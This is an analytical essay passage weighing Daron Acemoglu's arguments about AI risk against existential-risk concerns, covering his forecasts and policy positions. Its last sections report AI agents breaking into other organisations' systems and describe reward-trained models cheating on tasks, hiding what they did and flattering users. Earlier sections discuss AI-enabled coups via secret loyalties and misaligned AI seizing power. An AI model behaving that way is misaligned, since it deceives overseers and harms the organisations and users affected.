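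Warnings about extinction may not even hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns built on existential risk have not mobilised people for long, while messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern. If so, people worried about existential risk have a practical reason to talk about the harms on Acemoglu's list.

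Even if attention is scarce, that could justify moving only some of it. A government with ten AI specialists, all of them working on superintelligence, should probably reassign several. But scarcity doesn't justify reassigning the last one unless the danger is negligible, and a negligible danger would be a reason to stop even if attention were plentiful. Narayanan later separated these two arguments, giving up the one about distraction but remaining sceptical about superintelligence. In 2025 he and Sayash Kapoor set out their case in "AI as Normal Technology". AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that case, including the idea that one can label some risks "speculative" and give them a lower priority.

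### Corporation X

Acemoglu made a better argument of his own in *The AI safety debate is all wrong*, an August 2024 article for Project Syndicate that the Oman Observer reprinted. He complained that the debate was "focused far too much" on catastrophe from AGI (his term for what is here called superintelligence). He thought that treating AI as a person with values of its own distracts people from asking who controls it. For comparison, no amount of research on car safety would have stopped the man who drove into a crowd at a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017.

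He anticipated the reply that a superintelligence, unlike a car, might escape control, and answered with a thought experiment. Suppose AGI arrives in 2040 and AI does not act autonomously before then. In 2039, AI is already extremely capable, but people still control it through a company, Corporation X. Corporation X could destroy democracy and enslave people if it wanted to. It might also destroy democracy by accident, for instance by enriching its shareholders until inequality becomes too great for democracy to function. Safeguards inside the AI would not help, because the company could use its technology however it liked. A rival company might only make both more ruthless. So the disaster that people fear from AGI could come before AGI, and solving alignment would not protect people from it.

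The weakest premise is that AI will not be autonomous before T. Acemoglu protected it by defining T as the day AI starts acting for itself, if that happens before AGI. But the thought experiment also requires AI that is both close to superintelligence and fully under human control. If autonomy arrives early, in fairly weak systems, then Corporation X has even weaker ones a year before T and cannot enslave anybody. Once AI is powerful enough to make that possible, it may no longer be fully under human control.

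Acemoglu has since undermined the premise himself. In October 2026 he posted a series of questions about AI, which the economist Joshua Gans collected with his own answers. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) reports that Acemoglu objected to equating autonomous, goal-driven behaviour with intelligence, since plants and insects behave this way without much intelligence. If he is right, there is no reason to expect AI to become autonomous only once it reaches AGI. He also thought it obvious that current models were doing things that are "misaligned with human objectives".

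Corporation X also needs a good deal of alignment, because it can use its AI for any purpose it likes only if the AI reliably does what it is told. If the system misunderstands its orders or pursues something else, the company may fail to establish the dictatorship it planned. Alignment research could therefore make Corporation X more dangerous by making its AI more obedient. This is a serious point in Acemoglu's favour, but it assumes that somebody solves alignment, which is the problem the x-risk community is worried about.

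Acemoglu did not explain how a company would overcome the police, the courts and the army, or why a rival would be no obstacle. Competition might well make companies harsher towards workers, but Corporation Y would have strong reasons to stop Corporation X from seizing the state. He was right that a company can remove safeguards it controls. Removing safeguards that outside auditors or a regulator could check would be harder, and such safeguards are close to the stronger institutions he was asking for.

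Even if we grant every premise, the argument shows only that alignment is insufficient. A society that survives Corporation X still reaches time T a year later and must then deal with a superintelligence. Preparing for it would be pointless only if Corporation X were certain to win. Acemoglu's own wording supports this reading, since he wrote that "we will not be safe" even with proper alignment. That claim is more modest than saying people should stop worrying about superintelligence, and much easier to defend. Many people in the x-risk community would agree with it. *Alignment is not all you need*, a post on one of their forums, lists problems that would remain after a perfect technical solution to alignment, starting with the pressure on each developer to deploy AI before its rivals do.

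### Losing control gradually

Some writers on existential risk include harms like those Acemoglu lists in their accounts of how a catastrophe could happen. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI already does to politics and society may make other existential risks worse. If so, present harms are a reason to worry more about those risks.

The most developed version is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work and thought to run. As AI replaces people, that dependence disappears. Companies that keep humans in charge lose to competitors that don't, so even managers who dislike the change go along with it. The argument does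 not require a sudden leap in AI's abilities or any AI that seeks power.

Their best example is taxation. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and listen to them. Oil states need much less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. Machines that replaced soldiers and police officers might also obey an order to fire on a crowd, which people can refuse. People could still hold elections while losing the means to make a government respect the results.

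Kulveit and colleagues think that using one part of society to correct another may only move the problem. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Acemoglu had also argued that redistribution cannot replace good jobs, though Kulveit and colleagues do not cite him. In his story Corporation X has the power, but they think the owners of AI may lose control too, because markets and governments become too fast and complicated for any human to direct. At the extreme, people could no longer afford land, energy or food. They say that aligning individual systems is not enough, because this could happen even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

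This is a long chain of predictions, and little of it has happened. Kulveit and colleagues note that the share of American output going to labour has stayed around 60% for more than a century, through several waves of automation. Their case depends on AI breaking that pattern by doing almost all mental work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that the case also assumes AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. A society whose institutions are failing might struggle to keep building data centres.

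### Seizing power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examined something much closer to Corporation X. Anyone who seizes a country now needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. They describe three ways AI could remove that need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

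This supplies the mechanism that Acemoglu left out, and some of the proposed remedies are his while others are technical. Davidson and colleagues want several institutions to share access to the most powerful systems, so that no one group can use them in secret. They also want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and outsiders to check it for hidden loyalties. The training and the checks both depend on alignment research, which studies how to give an AI system particular goals and verify that it has them. Alignment researchers also have to answer the questions Acemoglu asked in 2026, "Which humans? Whose objectives?", and the answer cannot simply be the system's owner.

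The dangers from people and from AI itself may also be connected. In an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize the country for them, and they could not easily use other people to control it while it did so.

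## How capable AI will become: Acemoglu's forecasts and his later warnings

Acemoglu's first premise in 2021 was that progress in AI had been narrow and had little to do with AGI. He has since forecast that AI will have a very small effect on the economy over ten years. He has also signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is odd given that he had told people not to worry about it.

### Who decides what AI is for

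In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued that new technology does not make most people richer by itself. People with power choose which technologies to develop, and they tend to choose ones that suit them. Britain's early factories raised output for decades before they did much for workers' wages, which caught up only as workers gained unions and the vote. Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, thought the most interesting part of the book was its argument that this power comes largely from persuasion. On that view, the idea of AGI has consequences even if nobody ever builds AGI, because investors and engineers who are persuaded by the idea aim at machines that replace people.

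Acemoglu thinks this is the wrong target because people and machines are good at different things. He wrote in *World must carefully consider AI's purpose* that people form hypotheses from a few examples and refine them by trial and error with others, while AI needs enormous amounts of data and excels at finding patterns in it. He would rather combine the two. For instance, an AI tool could predict which pupils are about to struggle and tell their teacher.

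That example comes from *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026), an essay that the Chinese site Huxiu translated. In it, Acemoglu blamed the industry's preference for automation on large technology companies' existing business models, a concentrated market that keeps newcomers out, an attachment to superhuman machines, and a low opinion of human skill. He proposed taxing labour and capital at the same rate, so that taxes stop favouring machines over workers. He also wanted governments to subsidise demonstration projects, tax digital advertising and create a market where experts could sell high-quality data.

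The economist Tyler Cowen asked Acemoglu how regulation could achieve this when so many firms each decide how to use the same general-purpose AI. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), Acemoglu answered that he had never wanted a regulator to rule on which AI is good for workers. He mainly wants to change what technology companies aspire to, with policy supporting that change. That seems too weak for the problem he describes. If companies automate because their business models reward it, new aspirations will have little effect, and most of the change will have to come from the taxes and subsidies.

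### A forecast of 0.66%

Acemoglu circulated his forecast in 2024 and published it the next year. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics about how savings in one activity add up across a whole economy. For AI it gives:

gain in TFP = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu took both inputs from other people's research. One study implied that about 20% of the work in the US economy was exposed to AI. Another, on computer vision, found automation worth its cost in about 23% of exposed work. Multiplying these gives 4.6% of all tasks. In experiments with AI assistants for writing and customer support, labour costs fell by about 27% on average. Labour makes up only a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over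 the decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

He thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, where anyone can tell whether the answer is right. Other work depends on context and has no objective measure of success. If a quarter of the affected work is like that, and AI saves only a quarter as much on it, the gain falls to about 0.54%, close to Acemoglu's adjusted figure of 0.53%. He expects GDP to rise by 1% or 1.5%, more than TFP, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*.

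The result changes in proportion to either input:

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 40% | 8% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |

The theorem is accurate only for small changes, so the bottom rows are rough. But they show that the low forecast depends mostly on the share of tasks AI does. If AI did 4.6% of tasks for free, the formula would give a gain of only 4.6% in ten years.

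Cowen told Acemoglu he would be shocked if AI added less than the computer boom of the late 1990s, which raised annual productivity growth by at least half a percentage point. That is about 5% over a decade. At Acemoglu's average saving, AI would have to affect about 35% of tasks to produce it. Acemoglu replied that the 1990s boom came after about twenty years of investment, and that he expected a similar pattern now, with one or two very good years in an otherwise slower decade. He said he would raise his estimate "a little bit, but not radically".

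In *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, Maxwell Tabarrok objects to what the calculation omits. Acemoglu's forecast paper lists four ways AI could raise productivity: taking over more tasks, making workers better at the tasks they keep, improving tasks that machines already do, and creating new tasks and products. His figure covers only the first two. When he discussed new tasks, he concentrated on harmful ones, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation. He also left out faster scientific discovery because he thought it unlikely to matter much within ten years.

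Leaving out the benefits of new tasks is a serious omission by Acemoglu's own standards. He told Lichtenberg that the real way for AI to help people is to let them do things they could not do before, citing podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. He could fairly answer that companies are not building AI for that purpose, but that would justify a low estimate of the benefits, not leaving them out.

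Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks economists are wrong to treat AI as a tool, because AGI would be more like a new kind of worker. Firms can take decades to reorganise themselves around a new tool, as they did with electricity, but a skilled immigrant can find a job or start a business without waiting for the economy to reorganise. In Acemoglu's model, workers who lose old tasks can move to new ones. If AI learns the new tasks as quickly as people do, moving will no longer protect them, and it makes little sense to assume that AI will affect only 4.6% of tasks.

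Acemoglu answers that AI of this kind is not close. He told Lichtenberg that truly huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", and that AGI is therefore relevant to productivity forecasts and not just a theoretical issue. But his own forecast does not include an estimate of when AGI will arrive. He started from what researchers thought AI could do around 2023 and calculated what that would be worth. The 0.66% figure cannot support the premise that AI is far from general, because he assumed that premise in calculating it.

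### What AI has done since

That premise no longer describes AI accurately. By December 2026, a single model could write and repair large programs, interpret images, hold a conversation and prove theorems. AI had solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for generations. Agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps without supervision, often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

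Acemoglu told Cowen that the models had advanced faster than he expected when he wrote the forecast, but the applications needed to spread them had developed slowly. A month later, he said there was little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and that employment in customer service and manufacturing had hardly changed. He also said the models still needed "a lot of detailed babysitting", as Lichtenberg reports in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026).

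Acemoglu's favourite precedent is speech recognition. In 1997, the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking could transcribe speech with 95% accuracy, but consumers gained little from it over the next twenty years. Acemoglu blames company takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems. The comparison is a good warning against treating a demonstration as a finished product. But an AI agent can write at least some of the software needed to make it useful, which Dragon could not do. Acemoglu conceded to Cowen that agents might soon produce applications that small firms could use off the shelf, and that this would be "a game-changer".

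Mathematics is an easy-to-learn task in his sense because a computer can check a proof. Success there is weaker evidence about nursing or management, where results are harder to score. Acemoglu also argued in June that current models cannot read a room or connect ideas from different fields. The first criticism is reasonable, but the second is hard to defend because new proofs often make such connections.

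The forecast runs to 2034, so it is too early to say that it has failed. It could turn out right even if AI becomes very capable, as long as firms are slow to use it. An accurate forecast would then not be a reason to worry less about superintelligence, because a system could become dangerous before it raises GDP.

### Two signatures

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. The next day, Business Today's *'Father of AI' Geoffrey Hinton joins global plea to ban Superintelligent AI* (2025) named Acemoglu among the signatories. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers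 and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, also lists Stuart Russell, one of the four people whose warnings Acemoglu had dismissed in 2021. Russell said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

The release quotes many of the signatories but not Acemoglu. He said more about "We Must Act Now", a statement that hundreds of economists signed in July 2026. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* quotes him as saying that the current focus on AGI is "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". In the organisers' announcement (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), he spoke of an "urgent need to redirect AI".

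"We Must Act Now" warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The Stanford lab's announcement is dated 13 July. Two days later, Acemoglu told Cowen that he would barely raise his forecast. These positions are consistent, because the statement says only that this "could" happen, and someone can expect modest change while wanting to prepare for an upheaval. But many people in the x-risk community reason the same way about superintelligence, and Acemoglu had no patience for that kind of reasoning in 2021. The economist John Cochrane also rejected it when it was applied to AI's economic effects. He complained that policymakers were being told to act before they had any idea what they were doing, and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine.

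Much of the evidence suggests that Acemoglu signed the Future of Life Institute's statement for the reasons he had always given, not because he had changed his mind about superintelligence. In *How AI Fails Us*, a paper from late 2021, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues had already called the pursuit of autonomous systems that outperform people "both unproductive and dangerous", partly because it concentrates power in an engineering elite. In February 2026, he told Fortune that the pursuit of AGI was in some ways "a misguided agenda" with adverse social consequences. This view was compatible with the statement. Davies reports in *Leading AI, business, and media figures call for a slowdown* that its list of concerns begins with people becoming economically obsolete and ends with extinction.

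The demand for public support also fits Acemoglu's views. In another of the questions that Gans collected, Acemoglu asked whether a democracy could leave such an important technology to experts. He answered that if AI is half as important as people say, democratic institutions should decide its direction. A prohibition would also serve his older aim of redirecting AI. He told Cowen that he objects to the attempt to reach AGI through large language models because it is absorbing so much energy and money.

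Still, the statement also requires scientific consensus on safety and control, which has nothing to do with wages. By September 2026, Acemoglu was calling the prevention of rogue superintelligent AI "the more urgent challenge", compared with the wider question of whose interests AI serves. He had ranked them the other way round in his 2021 article. His advice has changed, though he has much the same concern with power and work. He could not consistently call for a prohibition on superintelligence and tell people to stop worrying about it, because a prohibition that depends on public support would need the support of people who worry.

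### Distorted intelligence

The remark about urgency comes from *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), which Acemoglu wrote for Project Syndicate after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Social Europe reprinted it as *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026). Acemoglu thought that the companies had trained the agents badly, not that the agents had become too intelligent to control.

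The companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for scoring well on a measure such as user approval, completed tasks or test results. These measures are imperfect, so a model can learn to cheat on the task, hide what it has done, sound confident when it is wrong, or flatter the user. Acemoglu compares this to social media companies, which also pursued growth and a few simple numbers. His explanation of the incidents agrees with that of Anthropic, which blamed recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task.

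To improve a model at legal work, a company adjusts the weights of its main model, the numbers that determine everything the model does, rather than building a separate model for law. More speculatively, Acemoglu suspects that each round of such training fits the model too closely to one measure and distorts its behaviour elsewhere. He calls the result "distorted intelligence", meaning AI that is capable but unreliable. He admits that the models are too complex and opaque for anyone to be sure.

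Acemoglu now suggests that AI may look general because companies have trained one model for many particular tasks. This new version of his first premise from 2021 is a better argument than the original because it allows for AI that can prove theorems and write software. But it is about how a model acquires its abilities, and the danger depends on what the model can do with them.

Gans replied that AI can be "super AND distorted". He pointed to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues the goal of making paperclips so successfully that the result is disastrous. AI safety researchers have traditionally worried about powerful systems that follow a badly chosen measure, the problem Russell's book illustrates with King Midas's wish. Acemoglu had described the same mechanism but presented it as an alternative to worrying about superintelligence.

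Acemoglu and Gans still disagree about what happens as training continues. Acemoglu calls today's AI "a brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to collapse as people demand more of it. If so, distortion would limit how capable AI can become. If Gans is right, AI can become more capable and stay distorted. So far the evidence favours Gans, since models have improved enormously at mathematics and programming while their developers have kept finding new misbehaviour. Acemoglu would need to show that training a model for one task makes it worse at others, but he only suspects this in the article and doesn't test it. He also wrote that he saw no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. Many people in the x-risk community might agree with that but doubt that the companies will manage it.

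Acemoglu compares the best models to cars with impressive engines but faulty steering and brakes, which nobody should rely on until they are roadworthy. He wants simpler measures that are harder to cheat on, and models that work only within a well-defined field such as law. He also thinks specialised models would spread power more widely, whereas one model trained on everything concentrates it. Cowen doubted this because open models that any company can use are not far behind the best private ones. Acemoglu gave about a 30% chance that competition would prevent the makers of the largest models from taking most of the profits, though he said he was making the number up.

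Gans thinks confining AI to safe fields would stop people from discovering what it is good for and would leave experiments to a few insiders. Most of the ways people use AI today would never have appeared under such rules. He would rather deal with problems as they arise, and he is optimistic because people have learned to live with one another's distortions. But a distorted person can usually do only limited damage before others step in. A company can run thousands of copies of a distorted model, and if the model is also superintelligent, people may not be able to stop it. Gans's objection to the term "distorted intelligence" is convincing, but it makes his plan to fix problems afterwards look riskier.
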